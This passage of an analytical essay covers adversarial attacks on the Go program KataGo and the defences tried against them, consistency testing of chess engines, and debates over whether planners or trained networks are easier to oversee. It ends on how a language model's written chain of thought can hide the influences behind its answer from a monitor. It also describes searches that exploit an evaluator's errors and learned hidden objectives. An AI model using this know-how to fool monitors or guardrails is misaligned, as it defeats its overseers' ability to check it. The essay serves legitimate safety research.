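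Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each new adversary, usually quickly, and kept beating all the earlier ones. It also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo at 4,096 visits. But after training once more against the final version, the adversary won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

A defence should also hold against attackers that were not part of its training. To test this, Tseng and colleagues took an early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary and trained it directly against the final KataGo. It learned its own ring attack, in which it leaves many stones open to immediate capture and then threatens to cut the ring at a weak point. KataGo closes the gap when it should capture one of the stones, and loses everything. This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. A second outside adversary won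 91 and 5 percent. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo considerably harder to attack when it searches a lot, although the 42 percent at 65,536 visits shows that attacks could still succeed.

### A network of a different type

As far as anyone could tell, all the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues replaced the main body of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant parts of the board in a single layer, and trained the new network from scratch by self-play.

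The transformer-based Go program is about as strong as top human professionals at 32,768 visits per move, by its developers' estimate. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against two professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found this program the easiest of all to beat with a ring of stones.

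| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's training as share of victim's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Outside adversary | 512 | 81 | 5 |
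| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The last column counts all the computation behind each program, including the earlier networks it grew out of. The transformer's figure is high because the transformer had little training. Counting only the additional training, the attack used about 73 percent as much computation as the transformer.

The other percentages make attacking seem to take less compute than it does, because most of the victim's total went to ordinary Go training, not defence. In the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114. The final defence took 85 GPU-days, and the adversary that broke it took 1,005. Resisting a known attack therefore takes little compute, but defenders must first find the attacks, which takes far more, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

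### Competing explanations

The transformer's vulnerability makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, although it doesn't rule out every explanation based on network design. Two findings count against the possibility that the transformer, with only 16 layers, was too shallow to follow a ring all the way round. The attack also worked on 13×13 boards, where a ring is easier to follow, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers had constructed on an 11×11 board. At 512 visits it gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning a position that Black wins. When the researchers swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 percent. Tseng and colleagues note that another team's hybrid of the two network types resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

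A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on the Alignment Forum, had suspected that convolution caused the weakness but dropped that idea after the transformer results. The commenter now suspects that the gift attack and the one with many capturable stones put the disaster too far in the future for the network to detect. Both attacks weaken quickly as the search grows, which fits this explanation. It can't fully explain the cyclic attack, because breaking the ring changes the evaluation even when the fight and the best moves stay the same.

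Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If it misjudges rings as always safe, neither side tries to capture one, and the game results don't correct the error. The transformer's training is consistent with this explanation. It became vulnerable early, and further self-play made it stronger at Go but no less vulnerable.

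However, this argument relies mainly on elimination. All the open-source programs that fell to the attack were trained roughly as AlphaZero was, and nobody in these studies trained a strong Go program by another method and then attacked it. One alternative is training against a varied population of opponents, as researchers have done for StarCraft II. Until someone tries this in Go, the cause could also be something more general about deep learning.

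Self-play rarely produces rings, so a lack of variety in the training positions partly explains the weakness. But KataGo has now trained on many ring positions and still loses to new ones. Although the attacks differ in the size and place of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it, a person who can handle one can handle them all. The networks seem to learn each family of rings separately. Each adversary also produces little variety. One built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, so a defence trained on its games would cover only a small part of the possible attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, which would require a much more efficient way to find them.

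### KataGo since the last published attacks

The newest KataGo network targeted in these attacks dates from May 2024, and several releases have followed. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describes a feature from October 2025 for handling blind spots during analysis. If a user follows a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program stores that finding and can use it when the user steps back to an earlier position. The feature was experimental and off by default. It also depends on someone leading KataGo to the missed move, so it would help a person reviewing a lost game more than it would help KataGo during play.

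The May 2026 version added experimental support for training transformers. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Better reading of ordinary fights is little evidence of better judgement about rings, and the older experiment gives no reason to expect that a transformer will judge rings correctly by itself. Apparently nobody has published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks, so their resistance to the cyclic attack is unknown. The earlier repairs suggest that testing the networks against old adversaries would not settle the question.

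## Testing a network by its behaviour alone

The Go attacks end with a captured ring of stones, so nobody can dispute that KataGo made a mistake. Most decisions offer no such proof. Even when nobody can say which move is right or read the network's inner layers, an auditor can still compare the program's answers with one another, train an opponent against it, or repeat its quick decisions with a slower search.

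### Answers that can't both be right

A consistency check tests a network on inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a team has to survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a forecaster gives the team a 50 percent chance of winning the tournament but a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

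In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the chess engine Leela with 400 search steps per position. They compared its evaluations, on a scale from −1 to +1, of pairs of positions that must have the same value.

| Change to the position | Why the value stays the same | Differ by over 0.05 (%) | By over 0.25 (%) | By over 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
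| Rotate or reflect the board | Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Play Leela's recommended move | The value already assumes best play | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | Each player inherits the other's situation | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Large contradictions are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move lets White force checkmate.

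The rows are hard to compare. The first row uses random boards with four pieces a side and no pawns, which rarely occur in real games. The low rate in the last row probably comes from Leela's design. Its network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its swapped version are almost identical as inputs. Passing this check is therefore little evidence of good judgement.

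More search makes Leela more consistent. With one search step, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 percent of recommended moves. This fell to 0.2 percent with 400 steps and 0.03 percent with 3,200. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because most of a search's steps go to the move it ends up recommending, and the search after that move examines many of the same positions. The two evaluations can also match because both searches make the same mistake.

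Random sampling finds few of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions. In three runs against Leela with 1,600 steps, it found 4 to 10 times as many differences above 0.5 as random sampling did. An auditor who reports a failure rate therefore has to state how the positions were chosen.

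Stockfish also failed the checks, both with its network and with its old hand-written evaluation, so an evaluation that people can read does not guarantee consistent answers. Swapping the sides changed the score by more than 0.05 in 25.0 percent of positions with the network and 16.4 percent with the hand-written terms. These rates are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish's scores reach −1 and +1 well before the result is certain. The hand-written terms should treat both sides alike, so their contradictions presumably come from the search, which may examine different lines in the two versions of a position.

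*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) repeated an earlier study of this kind on Stockfish and found the same contradictions. However, the earlier study had searched only 10 half-moves deep and used many unusual positions. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. *Beyond Accuracy* itself applies rotations and colour swaps to chess positions that language models evaluate. These changes alter the text a model receives but not the game, so they test whether its evaluation depends on the position or on the wording.

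A network's policy and value outputs can also contradict each other. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) could check an AlphaZero-style program on all of them. In many positions the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Such value errors may not show up in a program's results as long as its policy is right.

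### What a consistent program can still get wrong

A program that rated every chess position at exactly zero would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks. More realistically, a Go network that overrates a ring of stones will probably overrate the same ring on a rotated board. Comparing evaluations before and after each recommended move could expose KataGo's error about rings, but only in a game where the opponent is about to capture one.

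Fluri and colleagues also tested language models from 2023. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent in 19 of 175 pairs. When they told the model to write down the opposite question first and answer both, the number fell to 5. But failures on paraphrased questions rose from 13 to 18 of 104, and failures on a test of conditional probabilities rose from 30 to 35 of 51. These increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixed the others. A developer who trains a model to pass the known checks may therefore remove the warning signs without improving the model's judgement.

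Contradictions also differ in how much they matter. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures them by the profit that someone betting against the forecasts could be sure of, whatever happens. Suppose a model gives an event a probability a and its opposite a probability b. Under the betting rule in that paper, the guaranteed profit is

−2 · ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. If both are 0.6, the profit is about 0.04, and the paper counts anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure.

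### Stones that should make no difference

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for Go positions in which adding one or two meaningless stones makes a program blunder. They counted a stone as meaningless if adding it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points, which made it about equivalent to a pass. The estimates came from an "examiner", the strongest KataGo network available to them, using 800 search steps. Most such stones lie inside territory that one player already controls.

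An attack succeeded if the program chose a sound move in the original position but, after the change, chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which at least one attack on KataGo succeeded.

| KataGo's search steps | One extra stone (%) | Up to two extra stones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 100 |
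| 25 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 21 | 68 |

The attack could choose from an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game and needed only one failure, so these figures are not rates of blunders per position. A little search did not help, but 50 steps of search made the attack much harder.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the study's examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other ten after longer thought. They recognised every blunder made by a network without search, but only 70 percent of those made by programs with search.

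*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so an added stone makes it look as if KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues' results partly support this. When they averaged the network's policy over two versions of the history with different last moves, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone and from 100 to 89 percent with two. Some of the failures therefore came from the move history rather than from misjudging the board. They are still errors, but an ordinary opponent would have trouble causing them.

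### What the best possible opponent would gain

An opponent who can only place stones in the usual way is a more realistic test. Game theory measures a player's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains over the fair value of the game. The fair value is the result when both sides play perfectly. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and let the players alternate colours. The fair value is then ½, because any advantage of moving first cancels out, and

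exploitability = (best score any opponent can achieve) − ½

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of ½, the maximum, while one who chooses at random with equal probabilities has an exploitability of zero. But the random player only breaks even against the one who always chooses rock, so low exploitability doesn't imply winning often.

Finding the best possible score exactly requires going through the whole game, which is impossible in chess or Go. An auditor can train an adversary instead. The adversary is one of the possible opponents, so its score cannot exceed the best possible score. If it scores 0.75, exploitability is at least 0.25, and a better adversary may reveal a higher value.

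Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how close a trained adversary comes to the best possible one. They trained it much like the adversaries that beat KataGo. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the adversary found 93 percent of a trained program's total exploitability. In a larger poker game, it found 99 percent for a player who acts at random but only 69 percent for one who always calls. An older method designed for poker found 65 percent for the random player and 99 percent for the one who always calls. How far an adversary's lower bound falls below the true exploitability therefore depends on the method and the player, and in chess or Go nobody can measure that gap.

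The chess experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading. The adversary learned to exploit an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not the later ones. Yet the program could not beat Stockfish above strength level 5, so it was far from perfect. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed against the later versions because it never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from.

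Exact exploitability would be of little use in chess or Go anyway. A program that always plays the same way and loses to one ingenious line of play with either colour is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit. Tseng and colleagues define this as the smallest amount of computation that produces an adversary with a given win rate. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because another attack may need less computation. For a win rate of 50 percent, the minimum is no more than the computation used to produce the program, since a copy wins half its games.

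A stalled attack does not establish the minimum compute needed for a successful one. Tseng and colleagues report that the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. An auditor who had stopped the training earlier might have concluded that KataGo was robust.

### No losses in 400 games

After KataGo's developers had trained it on ring positions, the May 2023 network played 400 games against the original adversary at 1,600 visits per move and lost none. If the adversary's true win rate is p and the games are independent, the chance of this result is

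(1 − p)^400

which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.0075. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that this adversary wins less than 0.75 percent of such games. As a shortcut, the limit after n games without a loss is about 3/n, here 3/400.

The limit applies only to this adversary, this network and this amount of search. The adversary won 5.9 percent of games against the same network without search, and a retrained version of the adversary won 47 percent even at 4,096 visits. The 47 percent is consistent with the limit because the retrained adversary is a different opponent with its own p. If the network had played 4,000 games against the original adversary without a loss, the limit would have fallen to 0.075 percent, but the retrained adversary would still have won just as often.

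Even a 47 percent win rate does not establish any exploitability, since a copy of KataGo would win 50 percent. The result is still alarming because the retrained adversary relied on the same trick as a program that amateurs beat easily, and its training had used about 13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. A later adversary won 75 percent of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, so that network's exploitability with that amount of search is at least 0.25.

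### Checking quick answers with a slow search

Training an adversary can take thousands of GPU-days. A cheaper test is to sample positions, record the network's immediate choice, and let a much longer search decide again. Suppose the network is wrong in a share e of the positions, and the search repeats the error in a share s of those cases. If the search makes no errors of its own, the auditor will find disagreements in

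e · (1 − s)

of the positions. With e at 2 percent, the auditor finds 1.98 percent if s is 0.01, but only 0.2 percent if s is 0.9.

The value of s depends on the kind of position. It is about 0.01 with 2,048 search steps in the puzzles where Leela's final layer overrides the right move, but it can be close to 1 for KataGo's rings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* examined six lost games in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in those games. With 50,000 it found a winning move in two of the six positions, and with 500,000 in five. The sixth needed more than a million. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean either that the network is good or that the search shares its errors.

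Tseng and colleagues use KataGo's games against itself as a baseline for judging how well search repairs a weakness. They give one copy a fixed amount of search and measure how quickly the other copy's results improve as it searches more. Against the strongest adversaries, KataGo's results improved more slowly with added search than they did in these games. This suggests that the search is carrying over errors from the network.

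Shared errors can enter through the policy network, which determines which moves the search explores. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a famous puzzle with a forced checkmate that begins with a check on f6. Leela had not found it after searching 60 million positions. 92.5 percent of the search had gone to a capture on e3 and 7.4 percent to the check, although the policy had rated the capture only about twice as likely as the check. The mating line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the mate, so the early evaluations probably widened the gap. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes another forced mate that Leela missed after more than a million positions, and notes that alpha-beta search, the method of conventional chess engines, would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

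An auditor should therefore prefer a checker that searches differently and learned from different data. Stockfish searches differently from Leela, but Stockfish's latest network learned from positions that a Leela network had scored, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it used to be. The auditor should also read the search's values, not just its final choice. In one Go game that Timbers and colleagues describe, the value network rated a pass as a certain win. The search lowered its value to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the pass had already collected so many visits that the program played it anyway.

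Lan and colleagues had to deal with shared errors because their examiner used a KataGo network to check KataGo. They took the best move from the original position and made the examiner consider it in the altered one:

value = max(V, 1 − V after the suggested move)

where V is the estimated chance of winning for the player to move. With this hint, they could find mistakes even when the examiner was the program under test. But because the formula takes the higher of two values, it can correct only an examiner that rates a position too low. KataGo rates a doomed ring too high, and the hint would leave that error in place.

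## Is a system that plans explicitly easier to oversee?

Behavioural tests begin after a network is trained. Before that, a developer could also choose a kind of system that is easier to oversee, but researchers disagree about which kind that is. Some favour explicit planners, because the plan exists before the system acts on it. Others consider planners more dangerous, because a search can find harmful actions that nobody foresaw. Evidence from chess and Go can't settle the dispute, but it does test several of its premises.

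### The case for planners

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for developing convolutional networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, is probably the best-known advocate of planners. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, contrasted two ways to build an agent. It can map each situation directly to an action, which is how he describes agents based on language models. Or it can use a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total of

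task cost of the final state + Σ guardrail costs of the predicted states

where the task cost measures how far the agent is from its goal, and the guardrail costs penalise unsafe states on the way. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun considers world models crucial to systems that take safe actions. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction, and compares this to how careful engineering and regulation keep aircraft safe.

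One advantage of explicit planning is that an overseer can read the plan and veto it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and an agent based on a language model. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and then carried them out in a simulation. People who could intervene repaired some poor plans and some errors in execution. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse, and their trust in the agent did not correspond to whether it was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled the participants. Most adults understand these tasks, so a veto would probably be less reliable for plans that require expertise the overseer lacks.

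The plans in that study were at least in English. LeCun wants world models to predict abstract representations that leave out unpredictable details, and explicitly not to simulate the world or generate video. His example of planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The upper level of the planner sets the subgoal of getting to the airport, and the lower level fills in steps such as going down to the street and taking a taxi. The English labels make this plan easy to read, but a trained system would presumably hold its subgoals as activations that someone has to translate. MuZero's search has the same problem. A guardrail that receives only the representation also can't respond to a safety-relevant detail that the representation omits.

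A planner's goal is also specified separately from its means of reaching it, so a developer can read the objective and change it without retraining the world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a related benefit, which is that a planner can work out what to do in a situation it has never faced, whereas a pure language model needs training for every situation it may meet. In chess, the separation works well for the final goal, because the rules define checkmate exactly. But most searches stop long before the end of the game and use the value network's estimate instead, and nobody wrote down the criteria behind that estimate.

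The third advantage is that an overseer can limit the search, for instance to 100 steps, which restricts how far the system can look for unusual plans. But the fewer steps a game program gets, the more its choice depends on the policy network, which is the hardest part to interpret.

### How search magnifies an evaluator's errors

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 equally good plans, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score. The evaluator overrates that plan by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, because that is the expected value of the largest of 1,000 such errors. If every plan is worth 50 points and the standard deviation is 10, the winning plan scores about 82 on average. A plan picked at random would score 50 on average, so the whole excess comes from selecting the highest score.

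This alone doesn't make search harmful. Plans differ in true worth, and a high score partly reflects that. If true worth also varies with a standard deviation of 10, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 46 points above the average. On average, half of that is real, so the planner overrates its choice by 23 points but still gets a plan 23 points better than average. With errors of this kind, comparing more plans keeps improving the result.

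Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, but the evaluator wrongly gives it the highest possible score.

| Plans compared | Overrating of the top plan from ordinary errors (standard deviations) | Chance that a disastrous plan wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | over 99.9 |

The second column again assumes equally good plans. A planner that compares only three plans looks much safer, but only if those three weren't already selected for their scores. If they come from a network trained for a long time to score well with the same evaluator, most of the search took place during training.

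*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that planners will find such plans by default. According to the essay, an AI has only two practical ways to find actions that accomplish difficult things. It can search for actions that achieve an objective, or it can imitate people. Search selects whatever raises the score, so it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, for instance by forcibly drugging them. Imitation doesn't have this tendency, because most people aren't ruthless.

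LeCun's design is open to this objection. In a passage quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he suggests building basic drives into the system's cost function, including one that rewards it for perceiving joy in nearby humans. The system could satisfy that drive by drugging people. LeCun would presumably reply that guardrails rule this out, but then someone has to write a guardrail for every harmful shortcut or train a network to recognise them. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that the problem of AI systems following instructions too literally will return with reward functions written in code, which can't rely on common sense as natural language does.

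A network trained to recognise harmful plans may itself have exploitable errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which draws on the attacks against KataGo, considers the risk that an AI system will exploit a second system that helps to train or check it. The paper subjectively rates this risk as high when the main system trains on the helper's scores, and as low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system. A planner that searches for plans its guardrail will accept seems closer to the high-risk case, because it can try a different plan after each rejection.

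*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* makes a narrower objection. According to its discussion, planning itself need not be avoided, and the trouble comes from designs in which the system aims at an evaluator's output. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and builds an agent that seeks plans which a judge expects to produce many diamonds. A plan that fools the judge then serves the agent's aim perfectly, whereas an agent that wanted diamonds would have no reason to choose it. However, nobody knows how to reliably make a planner want diamonds, or how to verify that it does.

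Games provide evidence for both sides. More search makes chess programs stronger, even though they select among huge numbers of positions with an imperfect evaluator. The rules give them the true position after every move and an exact score for checkmate, which corrects many of the evaluator's errors. MuZero has neither, and where its learned model was poor, very long searches lowered its scores. A planner with a learned world model would have the same problem. The Go attacks are even closer to the feared case, because the adversary's training amounted to a long search for positions that KataGo misjudged.

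### Does a trained network stay close to its data?

Defenders of amortised systems argue that more computation can change a planner's behaviour without limit. Given more time, a tree search may find a course of action unlike anything it has chosen before. A trained network instead approximates the solutions in its training data, and better training mostly improves the approximation. If the data contain hardly any dangerous solutions, a better network should produce fewer of them, and the main remaining risk is that it generalises wrongly. Developers would then concentrate on choosing the data instead of writing a perfect objective. The network's abilities should also grow gradually enough to forecast. These defenders generally expect advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimisation, so they are arguing for keeping the share of direct search small.

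Chess gives the argument some support. Searchless networks played worse on very strange boards, whereas a planner with the rules of the game could calculate on those boards as well as on any other.

But a network that stays close to its usual behaviour isn't necessarily safe. When KataGo lost its rings, it was making the kind of move that had worked in millions of games, in a position where it was disastrous. Similarly, measuring how fast a network's errors fall on familiar data isn't enough to forecast how it will do on unfamiliar data, because nobody can list all the ways a situation might be unfamiliar.

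The source of the training data also matters. A network that learns by trial and error generates its own data by exploring. If it explores enough, the data will include the same harmful shortcuts that a planner would find, and removing them may be as hard as forbidding them in a search. AlphaZero's policy network suggests moves without searching, but it is trained on the results of tree searches. If those searches had pursued a harmful objective, staying close to the data would have preserved the harm.

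*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* accepts that imitation is safer but argues that it is too weak to produce superintelligence, and so expects developers to abandon imitation. It says language models still get nearly all their ability from imitating text. A commenter objects that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of their training. The commenter also thinks a good enough imitator could copy both how people invent things and the social instincts that restrain them. The author replies that language models can imitate what someone knows before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between. If the commenter is right about the training, today's strongest models are not clear examples of either kind of system.

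### Searches that nobody programmed

The argument for amortised systems also assumes that a trained network doesn't plan. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examine why one might. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively without searching for anything. They coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for trained networks that are optimizers.

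They give a simple model of when this would happen. Measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend them all on ready-made responses, or spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation. Training should then favour the x with the largest

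(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and building a search worth 10 bits uses 500 of that. With 10 kinds of situation, a network with only ready-made responses gets 100 bits for each kind, while a network with a search gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, the first gets 1 bit for each and the second gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Varied tasks therefore favour learned search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications, such as assuming that situations have nothing in common.

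Hubinger and colleagues named chess and Go as games where ready-made responses aren't enough, and suspected that a network playing chess well by itself would have to learn something like a tree search. Later evidence partly supports this. Leela's policy network looks ahead, though probably only a few moves, and nobody has shown that it runs a general search. The Sokoban agent fits the prediction better. It keeps a memory between rounds of computation, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search, and it constructs and revises whole routes. Some defenders of amortised systems reply that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room for a powerful search. Leela's short horizon is consistent with that, but larger networks have more room, and a language model can continue a calculation in the text it writes.

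A hidden search is a problem for an overseer because training scores a network on its outputs, not on its internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would behave the same in training whether it had learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would plan competent routes to the wrong targets. Its overseer would have neither of the main advantages claimed for planners, since nobody wrote the objective down and the plan exists only in the activations.

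Hubinger and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, programming the search explicitly so that the network has less need to learn its own. Leela is a reason not to rely on this. Developers built its network for use with an explicit tree search, and the network looks ahead anyway. The explicit search may even have encouraged this, because looking ahead is a good way to predict how often the search will visit each move. Hubinger and colleagues add that if the explicit search uses a learned objective, the training data still won't determine what that objective rewards in unfamiliar situations.

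### Overseeing a slow process and training a fast one to imitate it

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes combining readable steps with a fast network. Its method, iterated amplification, trains a model to answer questions too hard for a person to answer or judge directly.

A person, H, receives a hard question and asks a model, X, an easier subquestion. After reading X's answer, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H answers the original question. A second model learns to imitate H from transcripts of this process, so that H doesn't have to take part in every example. The second model and X then answer many more questions in the same way. In a step often called distillation, X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without the subquestions. At first X's answers are useless and H has to work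 without help, but as X improves, H can use its answers to tackle harder questions.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, whose network also learns to produce directly what a slower process would find. But a tree search needs to be given an objective, such as winning the game, whereas the objective in iterated amplification exists only in how the human overseer divides questions and combines the answers. Christiano thinks that a tree search for a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned with what people want, but that letting an aligned system think for longer might keep it aligned.

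The success of AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for this hope. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, points out that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale, without separating how capable it is from whether it pursues the right aim. A commenter on Christiano's post adds that every game of Go has a winner, so real outcomes correct the training even when both sides play badly. Questions without known answers don't provide this correction.

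The experiments by Christiano and colleagues show that the training can work when the subquestions are sound. They used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-written program took the place of the human expert, H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way.

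### What oversight survives the imitation

Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition, and that X will generally not solve problems the way H did. They regard this as necessary, because solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But an overseer who read and approved every transcript has approved only the training examples. The transcripts don't show how X reached a new answer, and they don't guarantee that X will answer unfamiliar questions as the slow process would have. One commenter on Christiano's post says the hardest part of the approach is making the imitation step safe.

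A network can be wrong even when the search it learned from is right. Leela's final layer discards some winning moves that the search used for training strongly favours. In Go, the search shared the network's misjudgement of rings, so each round of imitation passed the error on. An overseer therefore has to check both whether the search is right and whether the network still matches it.

Errors can also grow between rounds. If each of X's subanswers is wrong 1 percent of the time and H needs ten independent ones, at least one is wrong in 9.6 percent of questions. H may notice some of these errors, but X learns the ones H misses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a worse case in which one subquestion happens to trigger a serious failure that spreads through the rest of the answers. It still rates the approach's overall risk as only medium, because imitation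 gives X little incentive to look for such failures.

The overseer still controls the examples and can rerun the slow process on a sample of X's answers. For rare, high-stakes decisions, the overseer could use the slow process instead of X and accept the delay. The transcript would show which subquestions led to the answer and how H combined the results, though a network would still produce each subanswer without an explanation.

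## Language models that reason without writing it down

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Like a search tree, the chain of thought records intermediate results that the system uses to continue, and an overseer can read it. AI companies use a second model, called a monitor, to read the chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour.

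### Why a chain of thought is a weaker record than a search tree

A transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers, from bottom to top. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text at some point.

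A search tree's visit counts determine the move, but no such rule connects a language model's chain of thought to its answer. Suppose a user adds a guess to a maths question and the model gives that guess as its answer. The chain may contain a tidy derivation of the same number without mentioning the guess, because the guess can influence the answer through the activations alone. A monitor reading the chain would then conclude that the model had solved the problem.

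Extra text can also help a model without containing any reasoning. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition maths problems immediately and scored about 77 percent. When researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each problem as filler, the score rose by 12 points. The model presumably used the extra positions for computation, and someone reading the numbers would have learned nothing about that computation.

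Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may have written the text mainly for show. The same kind of check distinguishes information a probe can read from information a network uses. But even a chain that passes explains only how the steps fit together, not the judgement behind each step. A single pass through the network produced each of those judgements, much as a value network produces the evaluations in a search tree.

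### When monitoring can work

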